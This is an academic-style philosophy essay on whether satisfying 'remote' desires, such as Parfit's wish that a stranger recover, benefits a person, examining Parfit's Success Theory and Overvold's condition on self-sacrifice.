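# Remote desires: which satisfied desires make a person's own life go better

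## The desire theory and the stranger on the train

Well-being, or welfare, is how well a person's life goes for that person. A morally dreadful life can go well in this sense, and someone can do the world a great deal of good while ruining their own life. Philosophers who study well-being mostly want to know what benefits people intrinsically, meaning apart from anything it causes. Heathwood's *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* gives the examples of clean water and house fires, which make people better or worse off only through other events they cause. A theory of well-being is an account of which of those other events are intrinsically good or bad for a person.

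The desire theory, a leading account of well-being, is roughly the view that people are better off when their desires are satisfied and worse off when their desires are frustrated. People want good health and interesting work, but they also want a war on another continent to end, or a stranger to recover from an illness. A remote desire is one whose object seems too unconnected with a person's life to affect how well that life goes. Since the 1980s, desire theorists have disagreed about whether satisfying a remote desire benefits the person who has it, and those who think it does not have disagreed about why.

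### Wanting, getting and adding up

The simplest desire theory, the unrestricted theory, puts no limit on what the desires may be about. The philosopher Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, states it as three theses:

1. Every satisfaction of a desire is intrinsically good for the person who has the desire, and every frustration is intrinsically bad for them.
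2. The value of a satisfaction equals the intensity of the desire. The value of a frustration is the same number with a minus sign.
3. The value of a life, or of part of a life, for the person who lives it is the sum of the values of all the satisfactions and frustrations in it.

A desire is satisfied, in the technical sense used here, when what the person wants is the case, whether or not they know it or feel anything. If someone wants their brother to arrive safely, and he does, the desire is satisfied even if the phone lines are down and they spend the night worrying. Lukas adds that, on this theory, what is good for a person is the combination of wanting something and getting it. If someone hopes a stranger will recover, and the stranger does, the hope and the recovery together are good for the person who hoped, rather than the recovery alone. A person can therefore do better either by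 changing the world to fit their desires or by coming to want what they already have.

Suppose Ana has three desires: to finish her novel (strength 10), to have her colleagues' respect (strength 6), and for a sick man she once met to recover (strength 4). A satisfied desire adds its strength to her well-being, and a frustrated one subtracts it. She finishes the novel, her colleagues think little of her, and the man recovers, so her total is 10 − 6 + 4 = 8. If he had died, it would have been 10 − 6 − 4 = 0. His fate therefore makes a difference of 8 to her well-being, twice the strength of the desire. If she had never met him, her total would have been 4 whether he recovered or died. Anyone who thinks the man's health has no bearing on how well Ana's own life goes will say that 4 is the right total in every case.

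*A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* (Barrett 2025) describes two views of where such numbers might come from. Many philosophers take the strength of a desire as a basic psychological fact. Economists more often derive it from choices among gambles. If someone is indifferent between apple juice for certain and a gamble that gives a one-in-three chance of orange juice and otherwise water, then their desires for orange juice and apple juice differ in strength by twice as much as their desires for apple juice and water. The choice of unit does not matter, because doubling every strength doubles every total and leaves the ranking of lives unchanged.

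A theory that adds up satisfactions and frustrations in this way is a summative theory. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit preferred a global theory, which counts only a person's preferences about their life as a whole, or large parts of it. His argument in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best* (1984) uses an imaginary drug. Someone injects you with it, and from then on you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. You would prefer not to be addicted, but only mildly, because a dose is always available and the inconvenience is small. On a summative theory, the satisfied daily desires eventually outweigh that mild preference, so whoever addicted you made your life go better. Parfit finds this conclusion unbelievable. On a global theory, the daily desires don't count, and only your preference for a life without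 the drug matters.

Parfit rejects the obvious repair of ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Someone in agony strongly desires to be out of that state and would certainly prefer not to have that desire, so the repair would imply that the agony was not bad for them. Heathwood raises a difficulty for the global theory in the handbook chapter *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, because some people have no preferences about their lives as wholes and some cannot form any. The choice between the two theories also affects whether Ana's desire about the sick man counts. Any sum of all her desires includes it, but a global theorist asks which life she would prefer to lead, and the sick man may not figure in her answer.

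### Why look beyond experience

The unrestricted theory lets events that a person never hears of count towards their well-being. Much of the case for this comes from dissatisfaction with hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, describes a man whose friends betray him and whose acquaintances despise him while treating him politely to his face. He never finds out and never suffers for it. Later writers made him a businessman. In Lukas's version, he is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when in fact his wife and children hate him and his colleagues mock him behind his back. His days are as pleasant as they would be if the love and respect were real, so a hedonist has to say that his life is going just as well for him. Most people who hear the story disagree. A desire theorist can explain that his life is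 going less well because he wanted love and respect and has neither.

The same explanation applies to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users whatever experiences they like. Most people who want to write a book or climb a mountain want to actually do it, and the machine would give them only the experience of doing it.

It is less clear that the businessman's case supports the desire theory over every rival. Nagel says that people are unhappy to discover betrayal because it is bad to be betrayed. This fits at least as well with what Parfit calls an objective list theory, on which certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Being deceived might be on the list. Desire theorists can also appeal to Peter Railton's thought, reported by Heathwood, that what is good for someone must connect with what they would find at least somewhat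 attractive if they were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that people benefit from being given things that don't appeal to them and never will. Economists liked the theory for a related reason. John Harsanyi made it a principle that a person's own wants and preferences are the ultimate test of what is good for that person.

The desire theory seems to respect the individual's point of view without making well-being depend only on what happens in the individual's mind. James Griffin, writing in the 1980s, thought the theory's breadth was both its attraction and its great flaw. If satisfaction depends on how the world is, and desires can be about anything in the world, then a person's well-being can depend on anything too.

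### The stranger

Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease that people believe is fatal. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit knowing. On the unrestricted desire theory, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. He calls that implausible and concludes that we should reject the theory.

Philosophers know the case as "the stranger on the train", although this version has no train. The train comes from an earlier chapter of the same book, Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where a fellow passenger tells Parfit her life's ambitions and by the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed. He knows that they will not meet again and that the desire will not last. Parfit first used this example to make a point about time. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. For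 example, someone might want to go swimming this evening only if they still feel like it then. But Parfit wants the passenger to succeed whether or not he goes on caring. He applies the example to well-being only in an appendix, where he also finds it implausible that success he never hears about would be good for him.

Lukas, who defends the unrestricted theory, adds details to the case of the sick stranger to make the desire look as irrelevant as possible. In his version, Parfit's desire is fairly mild and soon forgotten. Parfit does nothing to help, has no wish to learn the outcome, and dies long before the stranger recovers. A reader who agrees that Parfit gains nothing from the recovery may be responding to any of these details.

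Parfit's explanation is that the desire is about the stranger's health, which is no part of Parfit's life. Heathwood objects that a team's victory is not a fact about a fan, yet it seems to be a good thing in the life of a fan who badly wants it.

Parfit's ignorance of the stranger's recovery may explain why it seems not to benefit him. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, changes the story so that Parfit later learns of the recovery, and finds it natural to say that he is now better off. Barrett considers a man who has wanted the recovery ever since the meeting many years before and is told of it when it happens, and still sees no benefit to him. Neither version isolates what the satisfied desire adds, because good news is pleasant and a hedonist would count that pleasure too. The businessman also poses a problem for the explanation, since his ignorance does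 not seem to protect him from harm. Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, develops this problem with two businessmen who want love and respect but have no belief about whether they have them. Only one does. If his life is better, a satisfied desire can make a difference to someone who is unaware that it is satisfied.

Barrett's man also never stops wanting the recovery, whereas Parfit's desire for the success of the woman on the train does not last. Barrett denies that the man benefits even though he still has the desire. So Barrett cannot fully explain the lack of benefit by saying, as one might in Parfit's case, that the success came after the person had stopped caring about it.

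The weakness of the desire is a less promising candidate. Lukas added it; Parfit wrote that he "strongly" wanted the stranger to recover. Yu tests it by imagining a Parfit who enjoys meeting strangers, forms a strong desire about each one's life, never sees any of them again, and has every one of these desires satisfied. If Ana wanted a hundred sick strangers to recover instead of one, and all of them did, these desires, at strength 4 each, would add 400 to her total, forty times what she gets from her novel. A small benefit is easy to mistake for none, but this one would not be small, and it still seems to Yu that the man who befriends strangers gains little from their good fortune.

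The remaining difference to consider is effort. Parfit does nothing for the stranger, and the case seems different when somebody has worked for what they want. Lukas borrows Joel Feinberg's story of Judy, who spends thirty years building up an institution. It collapses a month before her death, and her friends hide this from her. Many people would say that the collapse made her life go worse, but the story also includes her public disgrace, so effort is not the only difference between her case and Parfit's. Forrester has a case that points the other way. A deranged physicist badly wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime and runs experiments to try to make it so. If the number happens to be prime, which he could never know, it is hard to see that he has gained anything, despite his efforts.

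### Remote desires and worthless ones

The physicist's desire that the number of atoms be prime comes from an example that Forrester credits to Shelly Kagan, and philosophers use several others like it. Lukas lists a desire that people in the 29th century flourish and a desire that Napoleon's favourite colour was blue. Griffin has his own stranger on a train, whose ambitions he hears about and hopes will succeed. He also discusses the happiness of people in the 22nd century and Leonardo's wish that humans might fly, which the Wright brothers fulfilled some four hundred years after his death. These examples differ in whether the outcome is still open. No one alive now will experience the 29th century, but its people's prosperity is a decent thing to want. Napoleon's favourite colour was settled two centuries ago, so a desire about it is satisfied or frustrated as soon as someone forms it.

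The examples about Napoleon and the atoms have another oddity, which is that the desires seem pointless. Barrett warns against running this together with remoteness. The scope problem, as he defines it, is that many sensible and worthwhile desires have objects that seem to lie outside the person's own well-being. The problem of worthless desires is that some objects do not seem worth pursuing at all, and the classic case is John Rawls's man whose one wish is to count blades of grass. That man's hobby takes up his days and is as much a part of his life as anything could be. The two problems can occur apart or together:

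| | Worth wanting | Apparently pointless |
|---|---|---|
| Part of one's own life | to recover from an illness | to have exactly 92 friends |
| Remote from it | that a stranger recover | that Napoleon's favourite colour was blue |

The stranger is the only example that tests for remoteness alone. Someone who feels that Ana gains nothing from Napoleon's having liked blue may be reacting to the silliness of the wish. The examples of the stranger and the people of the 29th century are therefore stronger evidence than the more amusing ones.

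The distinction also explains why a popular amendment to the desire theory does not help. Many desire theorists count only informed desires, those a person would have if they knew and vividly appreciated the relevant facts. Heathwood gives the case of a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. If he knew, he would probably not want the pie, so the amended theory implies that it does not benefit him. Lukas allows that full information might also remove the wish about Napoleon, since anyone who thought hard about it might see that it is a silly thing to care about. But Griffin observed that his desire for the stranger's success could already be strong and informed. Learning more about the stranger's ambitions might well make him want their success more. Barrett extends the point to desires that are rational or that a person can justify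 with reasons. Wanting somebody else's life to go well can meet all of these conditions and still seem to concern the other person's good.

### Three ways to respond

Barrett sorts the replies to the scope problem into three kinds. One is to give up the desire theory. Hedonists can easily explain why the stranger's recovery doesn't benefit Parfit, since it doesn't change his experience, but they must again say that the businessman's life is going splendidly. Objective list theorists can deny that, but they must explain how something can be good for a person who has no interest in it. Doubt that this is possible is what made the desire theory appealing.

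Lukas instead accepts the result and says that the stranger's recovery does benefit Parfit. Barrett reports that most philosophers find this too much to accept.

The remaining reply, which has produced most of the proposals, is to restrict the theory so that some satisfied desires do not count. A restriction may concern the desire itself, such as what it is about, whether the person has made its object an aim, or for whose sake they want it. Or it may concern the circumstances of satisfaction, such as whether the person knows of it or still has the desire when its object comes about. Lukas doubts that any restriction will work, because he thinks each will either let remote desires back in or exclude too much of what made the desire theory attractive. The cases of the stranger and the businessman show how little room there is for a successful restriction, which has to exclude a recovery that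 Parfit never hears about but still count the contempt that the businessman never discovers.

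## Parfit's Success Theory: desires about one's own life

If the stranger's recovery does not benefit Parfit because it is no part of his life, the obvious fix is to count only desires about one's own life. Parfit called this view the Success Theory. Despite its name, it does not require people to bring about what they want, as some later theories do. If a man wants his neighbours to like him and they do, he benefits even if he did nothing to cause it. In Ana's case, the theory counts her desires about her novel and her colleagues' respect but not her desire about the sick man, so her total is 4 whether he lives or dies.

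### Preferences about more than experience

Hedonism also excludes the desire about the stranger, so excluding it is not enough to recommend the Success Theory. Parfit compares the theory with Preference-Hedonism, the version of hedonism he thought most plausible. On this view, pleasures share no special feeling. An experience is pleasant because the person wants it while having it, and painful because the person wants it to stop. Parfit takes from Griffin the example of Freud, who near the end of his life refused painkilling drugs because he preferred thinking in torment to being confused and euphoric. It would be odd to call the torment pleasant, but a Preference-Hedonist can say that Freud's life went better because he had the state of mind he preferred.

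Preference-Hedonism and the Success Theory both appeal to a person's preferences about their own life. Preference-Hedonism counts only those about features of that life that the person could discover by introspection. The Success Theory also counts preferences about the other features, and Parfit says this is the only difference between the two.

The difference matters when people are wrong about their own lives. Suppose that Parfit strongly wants other people not to deceive him, but they deceive him so well that he never suspects it. On Preference-Hedonism this is not bad for him, because his state of mind is the same as it would be if they were honest. On the Success Theory it is bad for him, because it frustrates a strong desire about his own life. The harm depends on his having that desire, so on this theory the deception would not harm someone who did not mind being lied to.

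The case for the Success Theory is that it gives the expected answer about both the stranger and the deceived businessman. It also fits an example of Feinberg's that Lukas quotes. Someone spreads a libel about a man among people whose good opinion he values, and he never finds out. Feinberg thinks this harms him because he has an interest in having a good reputation, beyond his interest in avoiding hurt feelings and lost income. Judy built her institution partly for the good it would do and partly for her own glory. On the Success Theory, her disgrace and the failure of her life's work are bad for her. If she also wanted the people the institution served to do well, the theory implies that their loss is bad for them but does not make her own life go worse.

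### The exile's children

Parfit admits that it may be unclear what the phrase "about our own lives" excludes. His first example is a desire that his life be one in which all his desires are fulfilled, whatever they are about. This seems to be a desire about his own life, but if it counts, the restriction may be useless. The stranger's death would be bad for Parfit after all, because that death alone would keep his life from being the kind he wants.

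Parfit replies that the wish is not really about his own life, and he compares its fulfillment to what philosophers call a Cambridge change. A thing undergoes a Cambridge change whenever there is any change in what can truly be said of it. If Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, he really changes. It also becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where, many centuries after his death, Parfit cut himself shaving, but nothing has happened to Confucius. Similarly, the stranger's recovery makes it true of Parfit that he once wanted something that later came about, but this gives us no reason to think that anything has happened in Parfit's life.

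He then describes two parents who live in exile and will never hear from their children again. One parent wants the children's lives to go well, and an avalanche kills one of the children. This parent might claim to have a desire about their own life, namely to live the life of someone whose children's lives go well. Parfit answers, as before, that the desire is about the children, so the death does not make the parent's life go worse.

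The other exile worked hard at being a parent and tried to give the children a good education, good habits and psychological strength. The education leaves one child unemployable, another has a mental breakdown and another becomes a petty thief. The parent's own mistakes partly caused these failures. Parfit thinks that this parent is worse off, despite never learning of the failures, because one of the parent's strongest desires was to be a successful parent, and that desire is frustrated.

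The children's misfortunes therefore matter to this parent's well-being because of what they imply about the parent's own conduct. The case would presumably be different if the parent had given the children an excellent upbringing and a war had ruined their lives. The parent's desire that the children flourish would still be frustrated, but Parfit would treat it like the desire of the exile whose child died in the avalanche. That exile may also have wanted to be a good parent, and may have been one.

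Not everyone will accept this verdict on the bereaved exile. In the handbook chapter, Heathwood finds it plausible that devoted parents sometimes benefit when their desires about their children's welfare are satisfied, and Barrett finds it intuitive that people can be better or worse off because of how things go for their children or partners. Most parents see how their children are doing and feel joy or grief as a result. Parfit's exile feels no grief, so a reader who still thinks the avalanche was bad for the exile must think that the death matters in itself. That reader has the same kind of reason to reject the Success Theory that Parfit had to reject the unrestricted theory.

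### Failures after death

Parfit next supposes that the children's lives go badly only after the parent has died. Some Success Theorists would say that this cannot be bad for the parent, because we should ignore the desires of the dead. Parfit thinks they have no good reason to say so. If someone asked him whether he wanted it to be true, even after his death, that he had been a successful parent, he would say yes. His desire applies equally to failure before and after his death. These theorists also agree that the exile is worse off despite never hearing of the failure. According to Parfit, death only ensures that the parent will never know, and if the exile's ignorance makes no difference, the dead parent's can't either.

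The argument works only against people who already accept the verdict on the exile. Anyone who thinks that the satisfaction or frustration of a desire matters only if the person is aware of it will reject both verdicts. Even those who accept the verdict on the exile may doubt that death matters only because it keeps the parent from knowing. The exile is alive when the children fail and still wants to have been a good parent, but a dead parent no longer wants anything. Whether this difference matters depends on the separate question of whether a person must still have a desire when its outcome occurs.

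Parfit's wording also leaves it unclear whether the children's later troubles make the parent's life worse or are only evidence that it had already gone worse. He says that the children's troubles "show" that the exile's desire is not fulfilled, but also that such troubles after the parent's death "make it true" that the parent had a worse life. If the troubles only show it, the failure lay in the upbringing, and nothing that happened after the parent's death did the parent any harm. If they make it true, a parent's success depends partly on how the children turn out, so if two parents made the same serious mistakes and only one had children who flourished anyway through luck, that parent was more successful. Parfit needs this second reading if events after death are to make a difference. It is a natural reading of a desire to succeed as a parent, but a less natural reading of a desire merely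 to have done the job well.

A Success Theorist can reject posthumous harm by changing which desires count as being about one's own life. Heathwood, in the guide to Parfit's appendix, points out that the philosopher Mark Overvold had proposed a similar restriction in 1980, and that Overvold's version rules out harm and benefit after death.

### The stranger again

Lukas attacks the Success Theory by changing the description of the desire. Suppose that after talking to the sick stranger, Parfit wants to live a life in a world where the stranger is cured, instead of wanting the stranger to recover. Because this desire is about his own life, the Success Theory seems to imply that the recovery benefits him. But anyone who thought that his original desire was irrelevant to his well-being will think the same of this one.

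Lukas expects some readers to see this as a verbal trick, and in one way it is. The new desire has the same form as the exile's desire to live the life of someone whose children do well, which Parfit had already refused to count. Living in a world where the stranger is cured would also be true of everyone else alive at the time, much as many people besides Confucius lived on a planet where someone would later cut a cheek. The comparison with Cambridge changes shows that a desire is not about one's life just because it contains the words "my life".

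It does not show which desires are about one's life, though. A strict version of the idea would count an event only if it makes a real change in the person. But the businessman's wife may stop loving him and go on behaving exactly as before, and the exile's distant child may take to theft, without anything changing in the businessman's or the exile's body or mind. This test would exclude the case of the stranger, but it would also exclude the unknown betrayals and failures that made the Success Theory more attractive than Preference-Hedonism.

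Shelly Kagan was drawn to something like the strict test. As Lukas reports, Kagan argued in a 1992 essay that a person is just a body and a mind, so a change in someone's well-being must involve a change in one or the other. He concluded that he had no argument to prove this, but found it overwhelmingly plausible.

Lukas replies that we should look for differences in the person's life instead. He thinks a person is probably a physical object, whereas a life is an event. Suppose you had an exact duplicate who was the only inhabitant of another universe. The duplicate would have the same body and thoughts as you, but would live a very different life if you had children, a job and a country to live in. A Success Theorist could use this distinction to explain what happens to the businessman. His life with a wife who loves him is different from a life with a wife who pretends to, even if his mind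 is the same in both.

But once relations to other people and things are part of a life, the stranger's recovery may count as part of Parfit's life too. Lukas thinks that the full story of a person's life should include what the person wanted and whether those desires were satisfied. On that view, if Parfit wants the stranger to recover, his life differs depending on whether the stranger does. A Success Theorist has to include the wife's love and leave out the stranger's health. The idea of a Cambridge change cannot explain why, since both are facts about how a person is related to the rest of the world. Parfit said only that the distinction he wanted was like the one between real changes and Cambridge changes. His reply to the repackaged desire therefore relies on a distinction that he has drawn by example.

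People can often tell what belongs to a life without a definition, so perhaps examples are enough. Lukas appeals to what a thorough biographer should not leave out. A biographer of Parfit would mention that his friends had betrayed him, but would be unlikely to mention the health of someone he once met. However, a biographer of the bereaved exile would certainly mention the avalanche. By this test, Parfit's verdict about the exile is wrong, so he must have a narrower idea of a life in mind.

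A test framed in terms of a life may also be the wrong kind of test. Kagan, in *Me and My Life*, argues that philosophers have confused a person's being well off with that person's life going well. Parfit moves between the two when he discusses the exile whose children go wrong, saying both that their failures are bad for the exile and that the exile has had a worse life. Someone who accepts Kagan's distinction could agree that the exile's life contains a serious failure and still ask whether the exile is any worse off. Showing that a desire was about one's own life would then not be enough to show that its satisfaction benefited the person.

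Forrester adds that, however Success Theorists spell out the condition, there will be borderline cases, and that they must explain what these contribute. Suppose Ana also wants, with strength 5, the town where she grew up to prosper. She moved away long ago but writes about it constantly. If this desire is about her own life, her total is 9 if the town prospers and −1 if it declines. If it is not, her total stays at 4. A vague boundary alone does not refute the theory, since most useful concepts have one, and a Success Theorist could give borderline desires partial weight. At half weight, Ana's total would be 6.5 or 1.5. But assigning the weight requires some idea of what makes one desire more about a person's life than another.

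Even on a global theory, which Parfit favoured, the Success Theorist still needs to say which preferences are about one's own life. If Ana compares two possible lives as wholes, someone must decide what the description of each life includes. She may well prefer the life during which the sick man recovers to an otherwise identical life during which he dies. The Success Theorist then has to say whether that preference is about her life or about him.

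### The fan and the author

While the stranger objection is that the Success Theory may include too many desires, Heathwood argues that it excludes too many, using the example of devoted sports fans. For many fans, the desire that their team win is as strong as many of their desires about themselves, and as important to their sense of who they are. But because the desire is about the team, the Success Theory implies that satisfying it does not make the fan's own life go better, however good the victory seems for the fan.

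On this theory, the fan can still benefit from the victory, because fans also want to enjoy the match and celebrate with their friends, and those desires are about their own lives. If a fan's desire for the team to win has strength 10 and their desire for an enjoyable evening has strength 2, a win that brings an enjoyable evening adds 2 to the fan's well-being. Heathwood objects that this leaves out what the fan cares about most. He adds that no hedonist would exclude the pleasure a fan takes in a victory, and he does not see why a desire theorist should exclude the satisfied desire that goes with it.

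The comparison with hedonism is not quite fair to Parfit. A hedonist counts the fan's pleasure, whatever its cause, because it is in the fan's mind. Satisfying the fan's desire also requires the victory, which happens on the pitch, so a Success Theorist can consistently count the pleasure while denying that the victory is part of the fan's life. But the Success Theorist cannot redescribe the desire as a desire to be the supporter of a winning team, since Parfit rejected the same kind of redescription in the bereaved exile's case.

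It is also hard to tell how much of the apparent benefit comes from the win and how much from hearing about it. Imagine a fan who spends the winter at an isolated research station with no radio and dies there without learning that the team won the championship. It is much less obvious that the win made this fan's life go better. If it did not, the example supports Heathwood's suggestion in the handbook chapter that the relevant kind of remoteness is being outside a person's awareness. Heathwood acknowledges that this suggestion has an unwelcome implication, which is that your spouse's affair does not harm you if you never discover it and it affects nothing else you care about.

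So the fan is a less decisive counterexample than it first appears, but it still raises doubt about where the theory draws the line. A Success Theorist might widen "one's own life" to cover whatever is central to a person's identity. The fan's team and the bereaved exile's children would then count. So would the causes that people give themselves to, and Heathwood thinks it would be wrong to deny that someone whose heart's desire is a just outcome could ever benefit from it. But this widened theory is no longer Parfit's. It excludes the desire for the stranger's recovery because that desire is not central enough to Parfit, whereas the original theory excluded it because it was about somebody else.

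Forrester makes the opposite objection, using a desire that is clearly about the person's own life. An author in a repressive country works for years on a manuscript and wants above all for others in his field to read it. A friend smuggles it abroad and publishes it, and readers admire it, but the author never finds out. Forrester thinks that people who deny that the stranger's recovery benefits Parfit should also say that this author is not well off, and for the same reason, which is that neither man knows his desire was satisfied.

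But something can make a person better off without making them well off. The author lives under a repressive regime and believes that his work has come to nothing. A Success Theorist should say that he may be badly off overall and still be better off than if his friend had burned the manuscript. His case is like that of the exile who failed as a parent, except that what he doesn't know about is a success. It would be strange to accept that the exile is worse off and deny that the author is better off. Only people who already doubt Parfit's verdict on the exile have a strong reason to doubt the Success Theory because of Forrester's case.

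Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of a desire "about one's own life" since Parfit wrote. Lukas said in 2010 that he knew of no plausible definition and that the theory's defenders were responsible for supplying one. Heathwood wrote in 2020 that the problem of remote desires still had no generally accepted solution, and in 2025 Barrett judged that no way of restricting which desires count had been very successful.

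Barrett also gives a reason to think a better definition would not help. He imagines a woman up for a prestigious award who accuses her father of wanting her to win for his own sake instead of hers. Whether or not she is right, he wants his daughter to win, so his desire is equally about her. Barrett thinks her victory benefits the father only if he wants it for his own sake. If Barrett is right, no account of what desires are about can separate the two cases. Overvold had avoided the phrase by asking whether the thing desired could happen at a time when the person did not exist.

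## Overvold's condition and the possibility of self-sacrifice

Parfit rejected the unrestricted theory because of what it implies about strangers, while the philosopher Mark Overvold rejected it because he thought it left no room for self-sacrifice. *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice* (Overvold, 1980) describes a father who wants more than anything else to send his four sons to a very expensive private college. He isn't rich, and the nearest thing he has to an asset is a huge life insurance policy. After considering his options, he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. Four years later the eldest son starts college, and all four eventually finish their education and lead happy lives.

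The father seems to have given up his own good for his sons'. Overvold argued that a popular kind of desire theory makes such self-sacrifice impossible.

### Voluntary, informed and worse for the agent

Overvold's target was a view that Richard Brandt had defended in 1972 and later abandoned. On this view, the best act for a person is whatever they would most want to do, all things considered, if they were fully informed. The argument against it runs as follows:

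1. An act of self-sacrifice is voluntary, so it is what the agent most wants to do.
2. The agent knows what the act will cost.
3. Some other act open to the agent would have been better for the agent.
4. According to the theory, what a person most wants to do when fully informed is best for that person.

The father most wants to die for his sons, and we can suppose that no further information would change his mind. It follows from (4) that dying is best for him. But then no other act would have been better for him, so (3) is false and he has sacrificed nothing.

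One objection to (1) is that people often do their duty without wanting to. Overvold answers that he is using "want" broadly enough to cover any motive, including a sense of duty, and that Brandt used it this way too.

There is a small gap at (2), because someone can know what they will lose by an act without knowing everything relevant to it. Suppose the college is about to close, and the father would have chosen to live if he had known. The theory then allows that his death was worse for him. So it leaves room for self-sacrifice by people who are mistaken about something important, but not by people who understand the situation perfectly. Yet we would be most confident that a sacrifice was worth making when the person understood the situation perfectly.

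*The Limits of Utilitarianism* (Miller and Williams 1982) includes papers on the problem by Overvold, Brandt and Thomas Schwartz. Schwartz imagines that he and his daughter both badly need medical treatment and that he can afford it for only one of them. Fully informed, he prefers that she have it. On the theory that whatever he prefers is good for him, her treatment is better for him than his own would be, a conclusion he calls preposterous. He thinks the theory amounts to psychological egoism, the doctrine that everyone ultimately seeks only their own good. It implies that a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades is doing himself some good.

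### The condition

In the 1982 paper, Overvold rejects the proposal to ignore any desire that has an unselfish motive. He thinks an adequate account must allow that an unselfish act can also be the best one for the agent, since a life of caring for others may be the best life for the person who leads it. Schwartz rejects a different proposal, to ignore ethical preferences, because not all selfless preferences are ethical. For example, a Mafia godfather may make sacrifices so that his son can prosper in crime.

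Overvold's proposal concerns the outcome that the person wants. In a footnote to the 1980 paper, he says that an act is in an agent's self-interest if and only if the agent would most want to perform it under two conditions. The agent must be fully aware of all the features and outcomes of the available acts. And the choice must depend only on the agent's rational desires and aversions for features and outcomes that meet this test:

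> The outcome can obtain at a time *t* only if the agent exists at *t*.

The "only if" is logical, so an outcome does not pass merely because the agent's existence would in fact help to bring it about. Overvold calls the agent an "essential constituent" of any outcome that passes. He argues that such outcomes directly concern the agent, whereas the others could obtain whether or not the agent existed, and so seem logically irrelevant to the agent's self-interest.

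| What the person wants | Could it obtain when the person does not exist? | Does the desire count? |
|---|---|---|
| to eat a good meal | no | yes |
| that the stranger recover | yes | no |
| that their sons go to college | yes | no |
| to be famous after their death | yes | no |
| to do their duty | no | yes |

If the father acted only on desires that pass the test, he would presumably choose to live. His death is therefore against his interest, and because he chose it knowingly, it is a sacrifice. Events he is not part of can still affect him through their consequences. If he had lived to see his sons graduate, he would have been proud and happy, and his desire for that happiness counts.

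Overvold saw two further advantages in separating what a person most wants from what is best for that person. First, psychological egoism becomes a substantial claim about human motives, to which anyone who acts ultimately for the sake of others is a counterexample. Second, we can ask why someone should be moral when it would make them worse off. Overvold suggests that the rational act is the one a person would most want to do given all their desires, so someone who cares a great deal about others can rationally accept a loss.

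The test is more definite than Parfit's phrase "about our own lives". It excludes the stranger's recovery and whatever happens to the exile's children after the exile has died. But it also excludes some desires that most people would want to count. Ana's desire for her colleagues to respect her fails the test, because people can respect someone who is dead. If we add up her desires as before but count only those that pass, her total is 10, all from her novel, whatever her colleagues think of her.

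The deceived businessman raises the same difficulty. His wife could love him and his colleagues could mock him after his death, so the condition does not count his desires for love and respect. Overvold could point out that nobody can deceive a person who doesn't exist, so an aversion to being deceived does count. That would explain why the businessman is badly off. It would not help with Yu's two businessmen, because nobody is deceiving them and they have no belief about whether anyone loves them. Only one of them is loved, and the condition gives no reason to think this makes his life any better.

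### While I am alive

A defender of the condition might reply that the businessman wants his wife to love him during his life, and that this outcome requires him to exist. But if adding "during my life" is enough to make a desire count, Parfit's desire about the stranger can count too, provided he wants the stranger to recover while Parfit himself is alive.

Overvold himself raises this objection in the paper that Miller and Williams published, and says that Philip Quinn was the first of many to point it out to him. His example is a man's desire that his present wife be happy. A dead man has no present wife, so this desire meets the condition, although the simpler desire that this woman be happy does not. Putting "my living in a world such that" or "my bringing it about that" in front of any outcome has the same effect. If these descriptions are allowed, the condition excludes nothing. Lukas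 later used much the same device against Parfit.

Overvold answers by looking at why the person wants the outcome. The person must be an essential constituent of the outcome and must want it because of their own involvement. Since people often have mixed reasons, he separates them by imagining that the person has no desires for outcomes in which they are not an essential constituent, and then asking what they would still want.

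Suppose the husband's desire that his present wife be happy has strength 8. If he did not care about her happiness for its own sake, the desire would still have strength 3, because he would prefer a cheerful household and take some pride in being a good husband, and only this remaining strength counts. Without his concern for the stranger, Parfit would presumably have no wish to live in a world where the stranger is cured, so none of his desire counts.

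This deals with redescribed desires better than Parfit did, since Parfit could only say that they were not really about the person's own life. But it makes people's interests depend on what they would want if they cared much less about others than they do. Suppose the father is reading to his youngest son on an ordinary evening. He wants to be there reading, an outcome that requires him to exist. But he might want it only because he loves the boy, and without his concern for the boy's good he might prefer to watch television. In that case, Overvold has to say that the evening benefits him only through the pleasure or other consequences it brings him. It is hard to believe that spending time with his children is not in itself part of what is good for a devoted father.

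### The cost of doing one's duty

Some acts that involve personal loss pass both the original test and the revised one. Suppose a witness wants above all to do her duty by testifying against her employer, knowing that this will end her career. She has no particular feelings about the victims. Her desire passes the original test because she cannot do her duty without existing. It also passes the revised test, since she will still want to testify if we remove every desire for outcomes that she is not a constituent of. Overvold's account therefore implies that testifying is in her self-interest, so it still rules out self-sacrifice for people who act out of duty, which is the conclusion he wanted to avoid.

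In *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, Mariqueo-Russell (2023) cites Stephen Darwall and David Sobel in raising this objection to theories that count any desire whose content mentions the person who has it. He thinks a similar criticism applies to Overvold. Someone who wants not to commit tax fraud, and doesn't, gets what they want, but refraining is often not in their interest, which is a large part of why people commit tax fraud. He takes a related point from Robert Adams about desires to be of service. If you want to help a friend learn to ride a bicycle and buy them an expensive one, it seems wrong to say that this benefits you as much as satisfying any other equally strong desire about yourself.

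Overvold's revision may help with the bicycle, since most people who want to help a friend want to mainly for the friend's sake. If a man has almost no interest in his wife's happiness except in being the one who brings it about, Overvold thinks it is not strange to count the desire, because the man is mostly concerned with himself. Overvold could say that the witness is likewise concerned with her own moral record. But a person can feel bound to testify without thinking about how good it will make her look in her own eyes. She wants to do what she must, and she would probably describe losing her career as a sacrifice.

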